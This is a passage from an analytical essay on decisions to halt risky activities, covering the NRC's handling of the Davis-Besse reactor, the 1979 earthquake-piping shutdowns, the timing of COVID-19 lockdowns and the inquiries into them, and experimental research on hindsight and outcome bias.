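The second question was much easier to answer in FirstEnergy's favour. Someone who put the chance of an accident at 1% could truthfully say they did not expect one, and still think 1% was far too high for a nuclear reactor. The director then asked the three dissenters whether they were comfortable with the outcome. They said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal disagreement, and on 29 November he accepted the February date. Nobody kept a record of who attended the meeting or how they voted, and the NRC took a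 year to send FirstEnergy its written reasons.

### The hole in the lid

The inspection found cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. But nine lengthwise cracks did, and boric acid had leaked through them onto the lid. On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy found that the acid had eaten away the full 6 inches of ordinary steel beside one nozzle, leaving only the stainless steel lining.

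The lining was less than a centimetre thick and was not designed to hold back the pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, if the lining had given way, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor and emergency systems would have had to replace the lost water. If those systems had failed too, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material into the environment.

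The emergency systems would probably have prevented a meltdown. FirstEnergy estimated that a leak through a hole 2 to 4 inches wide would damage the core about one time in 370. But the hole in the lid might have been larger, and the estimate came from a company that wanted to keep the reactor running.

In May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months after 16 February. If it had lasted only two months, FirstEnergy's original plan to run until the end of March would have left about two weeks to spare. The decision to let the reactor run was therefore a miss, although nobody was hurt. The delay exposed the public to the danger for nearly seven more weeks, though it did not cause the hole, which had been growing for at least four years.

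### The owner's costs and "absolute proof"

The inspector general investigated the NRC's decision about the order, not why the agency had overlooked the corrosion, and concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the decision "in large part".

One of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated. The director said staff should take costs into account as long as the plant stayed safe. One manager wrote in an email that immediate shutdowns would be "punitive", because plants would sit idle for a month waiting for inspection equipment. An engineer thought the country had only two suitable sets of this equipment. The shortage made a shutdown more expensive for the owner, but it did not make a running reactor safer.

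The inspector general also found that staff had informally adopted an "unreasonably high burden" of "absolute proof" for shutting down a plant. By law, the NRC could act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe, but many staff said they were unwilling to act without proof that FirstEnergy had broken a rule. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the nozzles, and FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine of them were leaking, but nobody had seen a leak. GAO called the situation a Catch-22, because the NRC wanted proof before ordering a shutdown but could look for leaks only once the reactor was shut down. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had faced a similar demand to prove danger.

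The deadline also became a distraction. The commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be safe on 31 December but not a few days later, and staff had no good answer. The danger from a growing crack increases gradually, so the same objection would apply equally to any deadline, including 16 February.

Some of the officials' remarks suggest blame avoidance. One said that litigation was so burdensome that the agency tried to be in a position for a "guaranteed win" before acting, and that Davis-Besse was a grey area. But fear of a lawsuit can't fully explain the director's choice. FirstEnergy's president had told him that if NRC staff remained unconvinced that the reactor was safe, the company would shut it down before 31 December without an order, so a telephone call would have been enough.

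### The Commission's defence

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003), NRC chairman Richard Meserve wrote on behalf of all five commissioners that one of the inspector general's findings was partly correct and the other four were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

Meserve's main argument was that the NRC's experts had agreed unanimously that running until 16 February posed no significant safety concern. They considered costs only after they were satisfied about safety. The bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and the NRC had drafted the order in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. If it had failed, the NRC would have issued the order without absolute proof.

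He also pointed out that the experts had been right about the nozzles. The inspection found cracks of the sizes and types they had predicted, and none posed an immediate danger. They had not known about the corrosion, so he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to condemn their decision because of it. This is an accusation of hindsight bias, and experiments have shown that people are prone to it.

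The hindsight argument is strong against anyone who cites the hole as proof that the staff misjudged the nozzles, but weaker against the inspector general, whose criticisms would apply even if the lid had been intact. The unanimity is also less impressive because it came from the second vote. The inspection findings supported both the draft order and the decision to drop it. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argues that the cracks and leaks confirmed the staff's fears. The reactor had been leaking in breach of its licence, as the staff suspected, but the cracks were not large enough to eject a nozzle.

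Meserve thought the inspector general had confused two grounds for an order. An order accusing FirstEnergy of a leak would have needed evidence of one. The draft order instead relied on a lack of assurance that the plant was safe, which required no such evidence. This is a fair reading of the draft. But the director who would have signed it told the inspector general that he had never been ready to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. According to Meserve, none of the director's senior colleagues remembered him raising that doubt.

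The director may have applied a stricter standard than the law required without telling anyone. He may also have settled on this explanation later. The inspector general investigated after the hole had become a scandal, when it was safer for the director to say that the rules had prevented a shutdown than that he had judged the risk acceptable. But he was not the only one to mention proof, so the stricter standard was probably not just his excuse.

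### A risk of 1 in 200,000

GAO found that the NRC had no written guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant that might be dangerous but was not known to have broken a rule. Staff used guidance meant for companies that wanted to change their licences. That guidance listed five safety principles without explaining how to weigh them or what to do if a plant failed some. On 30 November 2001, staff told the commissioners' assistants that Davis-Besse did not explicitly meet four of the five. The NRC later said the plant had met three of those four and that the other, which concerned monitoring, was irrelevant over such a short period.

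The one principle staff did expect the plant to meet was about accident risk. NRC staff put the chance of a nozzle breaking off and causing a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year. Multiplying this by FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for core damage after such a leak gives 1 in 18,500 per year. This was about five times the limit in the NRC's guidance, which generally ruled out changes that raised the risk of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 per year.

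The NRC (2004) objected that nobody had proposed running the reactor for a year. Staff had adjusted the figure for the extra seven weeks and got about 1 in 200,000, which was within the limit. (The multiplication gives about 1 in 140,000, which is also within the limit.) The NRC was right that seven weeks are less risky than a year, but its guidance treated the adjusted risk as only marginally acceptable and called for further analysis. GAO found no record that staff had analysed how much FirstEnergy's promises would reduce the risk. One official called the promises "window dressing". FirstEnergy's operator would have other duties, contrary to what NRC staff had understood.

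If the estimate had been reliable, waiting would have been easy to defend. Under the halting-threshold formula, a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage justifies a shutdown only if the damage would cost at least about 200,000 times as much as the shutdown. If stopping early cost $10 million, the accident would have to cost at least $2 trillion.

But the estimate left out corrosion. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, thought that the NRC should have anticipated it. Leaking boric acid was already known to have corroded reactors at French plants. In a 1994 memo, the NRC recognised that a leaking crack could damage a lid, but concluded that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse had also seen boric acid deposits on the lid in 2000, but had not understood what they meant or fully reported them.

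The NRC replied that leaks at the six similar reactors had left only dry, harmless crystals, and that it had understood from FirstEnergy that workers had cleaned the lid. The Justice Department was then investigating whether FirstEnergy had given the agency accurate information. The officials who made the decision therefore had an excuse for not knowing about the hole, but less excuse for relying on a single figure without estimating its margin of error. The consultants believed the margin would have been too wide for the figure to be of much use.

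GAO said that the missing guidance and records made it impossible to judge whether the decision was reasonable, and it recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC refused, arguing that its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and that senior managers should decide the unusual ones after consulting experts. Its reactor office later adopted an internal procedure, LIC-504, for weighing risks when an urgent new problem appears. The procedure covers some of what GAO had recommended.

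### Five reactors in 1979

The NRC had once been much quicker to order a halt. On 13 March 1979, it told the owners of five reactors in Pennsylvania, Virginia, Maine and New York to shut down within 48 hours unless they could prove that vital water pipes would survive an earthquake. Harold Denton, who then ran the NRC's reactor office, said the owners had no chance of proving this in time, according to the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979).

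The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed pipes for the plants using a computer program that incorrectly added earthquake forces algebraically, so that forces in opposite directions offset each other. A force of 3 units one way and 4 the other gave a load of 1. According to an NRC notice, engineers should instead add the sizes of the forces, which gives 7, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5. Between 10 and 13 March, NRC staff reviewed new calculations for one of the plants, Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Several showed stresses above the permitted limits, and the agency ordered all five reactors to close.

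Nobody had shown that a pipe would break, and a damaging earthquake was unlikely. In *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979), an internal memo written a month later, an NRC official reported that each site could expect the smaller of the earthquakes used in reactor design once every 200 to 400 years. The chance of one striking any of the four sites within three months was therefore between 1 in 400 and 1 in 200, and the pipes might have survived it. In 2001 the NRC's figures implied a chance of roughly 1 in 400 that a nozzle would break off at Davis-Besse during the extra weeks, and the NRC let the reactor run. The comparison is not exact, because the suspect pipes in 1979 included emergency cooling lines, so a single earthquake might have caused a leak and disabled the system meant to deal with it.

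Kenneke estimated that replacement power cost $160,000 to $450,000 a day for each shut reactor, and much of that power came from burning oil during a shortage. NRC staff did not weigh these costs against the risk of an earthquake. Denton told reporters that the agency was not allowed to consider the economic effects of its safety decisions.

Reactions were mixed. Time wrote in *Five Eastern nuclear plants are turned off for safety checks* that the order should reassure people who doubted the regulator, and the NRC received letters of praise as well as complaints. The Patriot, a Pennsylvania newspaper, reported that Eugene Atkinson, a congressman from the state, criticised the decision and introduced a bill to stop power companies from charging customers for such shutdowns. Witnesses for Stone & Webster told Congress that milder measures, such as running at lower power or setting up an earthquake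 watch, would have been enough. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, replied in a letter to Congress (NRC, 1979) that lower power would not reduce the stress on the pipes and that nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately.

Later critics have been harsher. In the blog post *without regard to economic and social*, Devanney puts the cost to the public at $350 million or more and argues that the plants should have kept running until their next planned stop and strengthened their pipes then. The figure is probably too high, because Devanney assumes that the country burned an extra 180,000 barrels of oil a day, while the estimates in Kenneke's memo add up to about 114,000. But the underlying complaint is reasonable, since an agency that ignores the cost of false alarms will tend to raise too many.

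A few weeks after the order, a minor earthquake shook the Maine plant without damaging it. Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island* remarked that the NRC had for once "guessed right". The earthquake was too weak to show whether the pipes would have failed in a strong one. Denton (1979) gave better evidence in a letter, reporting that the plant had modified its piping before the NRC let it restart on 24 May. This suggests that the concern was at least partly justified.

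The NRC ordered running reactors to shut down in 1979 but held back in 2001. Omission bias does not explain the difference, because a shutdown order was an act in both years. A better explanation is that in 1979 the computer error had invalidated the owners' evidence that their pipes were safe, so the NRC asked them for new evidence, whereas at Davis-Besse, NRC staff came to feel that they had to produce evidence of danger themselves. Yet in July 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*, the NRC ordered another five reactors to shut down and inspect their pipes after at least 11 similar reactors had developed cracks. In 2001, the NRC did not treat cracks at similar plants as enough to justify a halt.

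In 1979 the NRC said it could not consider costs, but by 2001 reducing them was one of its goals. Power companies had once passed most of the cost of a forced shutdown on to customers. After deregulation in the 1990s, shareholders bore more of it, which gave owners like FirstEnergy a stronger reason to argue for delay.

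## When governments imposed COVID-19 lockdowns, and what inquiries said later

The decision to impose a lockdown is comparable with the earlier cases, although a lockdown halts ordinary contact between people rather than a technology. Governments had to decide on uncertain evidence whether to stop something, knowing that everybody would notice the harm from stopping it. Speed mattered more than at Davis-Besse, where the danger from a cracked nozzle grew over months. In March 2020 COVID-19 infections were doubling every few days, so even the right decision could come too late.

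A lockdown was a false alarm if milder measures would have controlled the virus. Holding back was a miss if they would not.

### Britain before 23 March 2020

SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), part of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions during the pandemic. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, called February "a lost month", the newspaper Dawn reported.

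England's first COVID-19 death came on 5 March. A week later the government asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised everyone to keep their distance from others and asked whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. It closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March, and on 23 March Prime Minister Boris Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

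Officials delayed partly because nobody knew how far the virus had spread, since Britain could test few people, and because the health department had given misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. They also planned at first to slow the epidemic rather than stop it. Some hesitated to act before other countries did. The BBC reported the Inquiry's finding that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want Britain to be the first to give up on containing the virus, although containment had failed by 12 March. Waiting for others to act first is a familiar way to avoid blame, but Whitty may have thought that the World Health Organization was better placed to judge.

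The most disputed reason was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions and start to ignore them. If so, a government should save its strictest measures for the peak of the epidemic. This reason is a prediction about the public rather than a fear of blame, since even a minister who cared only about saving lives would want to know whether it was true. Hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning the evidence for it. Hallett found that behavioural advice came from several overlapping teams and that nobody was accountable for the advice on fatigue, which is another example of the problem of many hands.

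A witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) blames the initial delay on the fear that people would tire of restrictions. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, is more cautious, because SAGE itself recommended a lockdown no more than a week before it happened. She thinks the idea of fatigue probably kept officials from seriously considering a lockdown, but that nobody can know whether better advice would have changed the date. People complied well with the first lockdown.

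### "Too little, too late"

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of the UK's four governments (the British government and those of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) as a repeated case of "too little, too late". It concludes that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

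The Inquiry also rejects the criticism that the four governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, because by then all of them had clear advice that they had to. But it finds that if they had introduced milder restrictions before 16 March, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Hallett stressed in a statement, *Module 2 Report*, that she does not advocate lockdowns.

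If she is right, ministers who put off a mild halt to spare the public ended up ordering a much harsher one. An official who compares acting today with never acting will overlook the possibility that delay leads to a harsher halt.

### Where the 23,000 comes from

The number comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a study by a team largely from Imperial College London. Their model divided England into seven regions and tracked people of different ages from infection to recovery or death. They adjusted it until it matched the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. In the fitted model, each infected person passed the virus to 2.8 others at the start of the epidemic and to 0.68 by mid-April, so the outbreak was shrinking. The team then reran the model with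 the restrictions starting at different times:

| Start of restrictions | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A week makes such a difference because infections grow exponentially early on. If infections double every five days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/5), or about 2.6. Ending restrictions later does much less good, because by then infections are falling. Knock and colleagues estimated that extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, roughly a third of the number that starting one week earlier would have prevented by July.

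The interval implies that the earlier start would have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. In its executive summary, the Inquiry nevertheless wrote that modelling had "established" the figure. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, objected in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this wording overstated the certainty. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed to the regulator that the scenario started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The Inquiry's summary had described the effect of moving the lockdown alone.

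In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive. He said that the verdict on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model, and that the original paper had not made clear that it moved the voluntary measures earlier too. Both points are fair, but the correction still matters for judging the lockdown's own effect. The 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by a week's delay in the whole response, and an unknown share of them is due to the delay in voluntary measures.

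Another modelling study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, attributes more harm to the delay. It estimates that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths in England by 1 June and cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Both studies assume that the restrictions caused the fall in infections, so they support each other less than they seem to.

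### Did infections fall before the lockdown?

Critics dispute that assumption. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. Honigsbaum, in *Lockdown Redux*, replies that Hallett's job was to assess how ministers made decisions, not to audit the epidemiology, and that she did take evidence from Heneghan. His reply defends how she ran the Inquiry but gives no reason to trust the estimate of 23,000 lives.

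Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) make the more detailed objection in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*. In country after country, cases rose until the government imposed a lockdown and then fell. Wood and colleagues point out that this pattern was inevitable, and so isn't proof that lockdowns turned the epidemic round, because no government would take so drastic a step while cases were falling, and every wave falls eventually. Cases and deaths also lag behind infections. By the paper's figures, half of those who died did so more than 23 days after catching the virus, so deaths could go on rising for weeks after infections had peaked.

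They therefore worked backwards from daily deaths in English hospitals to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. Wood had first done this in 2020 and found that new infections peaked well before 23 March. A rival analysis that year estimated that infections surged until the lockdown, but it assumed that transmission stayed constant afterwards. Wood and colleagues argue that this assumption distorted the result, because key workers kept mixing and made up a growing share of new infections.

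The critics' own method also has a weakness. Estimating a smooth curve can blur a sudden drop and make it seem to begin earlier, although they chose a technique meant to limit this. If they are right, the compulsory lockdown may have been unnecessary, because the voluntary measures and the public's own caution would have been enough to turn the wave. Taking the same steps a week earlier would then have saved many lives without a lockdown, which puts the critics closer to the Inquiry on early action than they sound.

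They also think that forecasters exaggerated the danger. Sociable and susceptible people tend to catch a virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly among the rest. If x is the share of people who would eventually catch an uncontrolled virus, R the number each case infects at the start and λ a measure of how much people differ, then:

x = 1 − (1 + (λ − 1)Rx)^(−1/(λ − 1))

With R at 2.8 and λ at 1.2, roughly the value in the models that SAGE used, 86% of people catch the virus. Raising λ to 2.9, an estimate for England and Scotland that Wood and colleagues cite, lowers that to 49%. If deaths had fallen in proportion, the forecast of half a million British deaths without restrictions would have dropped to just under 300,000, which would still hardly have made doing nothing acceptable.

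### The price of a week

Wood and colleagues calculate that all Britain's restrictions saved at most 300,000 lives, or about 3 million years of life at ten years per person. They put the cost at £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output, or more than £300,000 per year of life saved. The health service usually pays no more than £30,000 for each year of life a drug adds. The comparison overstates the cost of the restrictions, because frightened people would have stayed at home and damaged the economy anyway.

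They also warn that recessions shorten lives. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of English areas and the rest widened by the equivalent of 9 to 12 million years of life across the UK. A similar effect after the pandemic would take away more years of life than the restrictions saved. But it is hard to know how much of that widening the crisis caused, or how much of any future widening a government could prevent by leaving businesses open during an epidemic.

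The choice on 16 March was whether to lock down or give the voluntary measures another week. The halting-threshold formula fits that choice better than these totals do, with p as the probability that the voluntary measures would fail. Suppose F, the loss if the lockdown was needless, is £10 billion for a week, roughly a quarter of what Britain produced in a week before the pandemic. If M is the value of the 23,000 lives at £30,000 per year of life, it comes to £6.9 billion, and the threshold is 10 / (10 + 6.9), or 59%. British transport planners value preventing a road death at about £2 million, which would raise M to £46 billion and lower the threshold to 18%.

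So two ministers who agreed on the science could have disagreed about the lockdown because they valued lives differently. Both thresholds should be somewhat higher, since part of the 23,000 is due to the voluntary measures. The formula also assumes that an earlier lockdown would have cost nothing extra if it was needed, which is true only if starting a week earlier meant finishing at least a week earlier. The study in which the lockdown was halved to 35 days suggests that it would have. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown would have left fewer people immune and could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also acted sooner in the autumn.

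### The autumn of 2020

By autumn, ministers could much less plausibly plead ignorance. The British government had lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July, despite advice that this was risky, and by mid-August each case in every region was infecting more than one other person on average. In September ministers limited gatherings to six people, and in October they added local restrictions. Knock and colleagues estimate that in most regions these measures slowed the epidemic's growth but did not stop it. England locked down again on 5 November.

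The Inquiry finds that if the government had imposed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October, the November lockdown could have been shorter or perhaps avoided. It also criticises Wales, where ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed to do more but did not begin a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers chose four weeks of restrictions, although their advisers wanted six.

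The claim that a circuit breaker could have avoided the November lockdown is optimistic. During that lockdown, each case infected 0.88 others on average. If one infection takes about six days to lead to the next, two weeks at that rate would cut new infections by only about a quarter. To avoid the lockdown, the government would have needed to make the circuit breaker stricter than the lockdown was, or keep firm restrictions in place after the circuit breaker ended.

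Scotland provides better evidence for acting early. Its government quickly imposed strict local measures that autumn, cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown at that stage. However, Scotland differs from England in other ways that could also explain the slower growth. When the more infectious Alpha variant spread at the end of the year, all four governments waited until infections were critical.

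British ministers may have hesitated in the autumn because they now knew how much harm a lockdown did, which is a legitimate reason to set a higher threshold for imposing another. They may also have been unwilling to reverse the reopening they had ordered in July, as in the cases of escalation of commitment. Either motive would have produced the same delay. They had changed their behaviour by the spring of 2021, when the Delta variant arrived and all four UK governments postponed planned reopenings so that more people could be vaccinated first.

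### Verdicts in New Zealand, Sweden and Australia

New Zealand closed its borders and locked down early to eliminate the virus. The first phase of its official inquiry found in November 2024 that these measures had prevented widespread infection, RNZ (2024) reported. But according to the NZ Herald's *The Royal Commission of Inquiry into Covid-19 has released its first phase*, the inquiry also found that officials later applied some vaccine requirements too broadly and for too long, which harmed families and may have weakened the trust a future response will need.

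The Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned covered decisions from February 2021 to October 2022 in its second-phase report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026). The commission judged them "balanced and reasonable" overall, but said that some restrictions went too far and that the government was too slow to lift them, according to Newstalk ZB's *Covid 19 inquiry commission criticises length of Auckland lockdown and government spending*. The clearest example is the Auckland lockdown of late 2021, which lasted about three and a half months. It ran six days longer than the director-general of health had recommended, according to 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026).

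Six days is a small excess, and waiting had some benefit because more people were getting vaccinated every day. The episode still shows how a halt can reverse which choice is the default. Before a lockdown, ministers risk blame for closing the city, but once it is under way and people have begun to treat the restrictions as normal, ministers risk blame for whatever happens after they reopen. None of the UK's governments had a plan for ending their first lockdown when they began it.

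In its final report, in February 2022, Sweden's Corona Commission reached a different verdict on compulsion from the British inquiry's. Sweden never imposed a general lockdown and relied mostly on advice. The commission thought this was fundamentally the right choice, partly because it left people more of their freedom. But like the British inquiry, it found that its government had acted too late, saying that stronger measures should have been taken in February and March 2020. It had earlier found that the country had failed to protect old people in care.

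Australia's national inquiry, which reported in October 2024, praised the speed of the early response. It also found that trust had fallen as restrictions continued and that Australians would probably not accept many of the same measures again. The inquiry could not fully assess the lockdowns because state governments had imposed most of them, and its terms of reference excluded decisions that states had made on their own.

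The inquiries also differed in how fully they weighed the harm that restrictions did. The New Zealand and Australian reports count lost trust as a separate harm, because it makes the next halt harder to enforce. New Zealand's second phase also examined economic policy and the effects on social cohesion. The British Inquiry criticised ministers for giving too little thought to how restrictions would affect vulnerable people, but it left the economy, children and the wider effects on society to later reports. It therefore judged the timing of the lockdown before it had finished assessing the harm from restrictions. This order matters less for its claim that early, mild steps might have avoided a lockdown, since those steps would have reduced harm from both the virus and the restrictions.

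### What voters did

Lockdowns were not deeply unpopular at first, although they should have been if voters punished governments for visible, costly halts. The political scientist Damien Bol and colleagues used a survey that happened to be running in Western Europe in March and April 2020 to compare people who answered just before their country locked down with people who answered just after. Those who answered afterwards had more trust in the government and were more likely to say they would vote for the leader's party.

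The lockdown may not have caused the rise in trust, because the epidemic was getting worse at the same time. Dominik Schraff found in Dutch survey data from the same month that trust was already rising before the lockdown, and that the lockdown's apparent effect disappeared once he accounted for this trend. He attributes the rise to anxiety about growing case numbers. Even on his reading, the lockdown did not reduce support for the government.

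This differs from the preparedness spending that American voters ignored, probably because people could see the danger in reports from Italian hospitals. Officials could also influence how large the danger seemed. On 22 March 2020, a group of behavioural scientists advising the British government recommended "hard hitting emotional messaging" for people who did not feel threatened enough. A government that frightens voters can expect less blame for a halt, at least while they stay frightened.

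Support did not always last. In October 2020 Jacinda Ardern's Labour Party won half the vote in New Zealand, its best result in decades. Three years later, under a new leader, it won 27% and lost power. Inflation and other complaints contributed to that defeat, so it is weak evidence that voters punished Labour for lockdowns. The second phase of the inquiry came from two governing parties' coalition agreements, and Labour's former deputy prime minister, Grant Robertson, refused to appear at what he called "show trials". When the report came out, the health minister, Simeon Brown, emphasised its criticisms. His statement, the National Party's *Covid-19 inquiry released* (2026), quoted a former minister's concession that by the end of 2021 the health benefits of lockdowns did not "emphatically outweigh" the costs.

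Voters elsewhere were more forgiving. The Australian state of Victoria comfortably re-elected its Labor government in November 2022, although its capital, Melbourne, had spent longer in lockdown than almost any other city. In Britain, the scandal that most damaged Johnson concerned parties that he and his staff had held during lockdown, and people were angry that they had broken the rules rather than that they had imposed them.

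## Hindsight in the inquiries that assign blame

Investigators who judged how governments had handled COVID-19 knew how many people had died, but ministers had not known this when they made their decisions. An investigator who knows the outcome may overestimate how foreseeable it was, which is hindsight bias. An investigator who judges the original risk correctly may still blame an official for bad luck. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what people knew at the time.

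### How an ending changes the odds

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the description and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others made the same estimates after also reading that one of the four had happened, which was often untrue. Students who read no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding estimates were 21% and 38%. In all 24 comparisons, reading an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

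Telling students to answer as if they did not know the outcome barely helped. The average rise was still 9.2 points, and it was 8.7 points when they had to guess what uninformed students had answered. An inquiry faces a similar task when it works out what an official could have foreseen.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read of a British victory thought this mattered a great deal, much more than those who read of a Gurkha victory did. Similarly, an old memo about corrosion probably looks more important after someone finds a hole in a reactor.

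On average, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Doubling the odds turns a 10% risk into 18%, but a 1% risk into only 2%. An investigator who thought officials should halt a technology at a 5% risk would reach the same verdict on a 1% risk with or without the bias. The bias matters most when the real risk was close to the halting threshold. However, the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, and none of Fischhoff's outcomes was as improbable as a reactor accident.

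FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the study and two failed ones. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants. But the bias is probably real and modest in size. Researchers have found it in many other experiments, and *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) cites two meta-analyses that put the average effect at small or small to medium.

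### Bad luck and bad decisions

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the exact risks of each decision to isolate the effect of its outcome on their judgments. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes ought to count said no, but those seven also showed outcome bias.

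Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 online participants, each of whom read only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Most participants thought it fair to consider the outcome. Only 44 said it should not count, and they were also biased.

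Investigators would sometimes be right to treat a disaster as evidence that an official was careless. Suppose careful officials accept a 1% risk of disaster, careless ones accept 10%, and the two are equally common. After a disaster, the chance that the official in charge was careless is 10 / (10 + 1), or 91%. Investigators who know nothing else therefore have good reason to be suspicious. Once they have established what the official knew and did, the disaster adds little evidence. Courts have not settled on when to use such evidence, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes them for treating it in a "scattershot fashion". The participants who rated the doctor had no such reason to consider the outcome, because the researchers had given them all the relevant information.

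### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision more like a regulator's. A city has built a drawbridge, and ice or debris caught under it in winter could flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The precaution is therefore worth buying if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%. (This is simpler than the earlier formula for a halt because the city pays the operator whether or not the river rises.)

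Seventy-six Stanford students listened to half an hour of testimony. Some acted as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire an operator, and 24% chose to. The others acted as jurors after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57% held the city liable. The judge warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. This had no effect, as 56% of them found against the city, compared with 58% of the other jurors.

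The jurors may have been harsher partly because a trial prompts people to look for fault. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, avoided this problem by asking everyone the same questions. In their story, a farmer skips flood barriers for one year and spends the money on her workers' kitchens. Participants read either that the river stayed low or that it flooded and killed a worker and two children. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. They also blamed her more (by 0.70 standard deviations) and wanted a much heavier punishment (by 1.18 standard deviations).

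When other participants saw both endings side by side, most judged the two farmers equally negligent, but about half still punished them differently. In the first experiment, only about a third of the effect on punishment came from people thinking the flood more likely or the farmer more negligent. An official could therefore still lose their job even if an inquiry corrected its estimate of the risk and concluded that nobody could have foreseen the disaster.

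Professional training does not remove the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers. Judges who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence, than judges who did not know. Judges may still be less prone to the bias than lay jurors, according to evidence cited in Bigus and Georgiou's *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (2025).

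### After a halt, when nothing happens

These experiments all concern someone who took a risk. An official who halts a technology faces the opposite problem, because if no disaster follows, people may conclude there was never much danger.

There is less evidence for this. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had to events that did not happen. Baron and Hershey found a similar effect on judgments of decisions. Forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30, and rated a choice about 5 points lower when the rejected gamble turned out better. An official who refuses a drug that later succeeds abroad has likewise rejected the option that turned out better.

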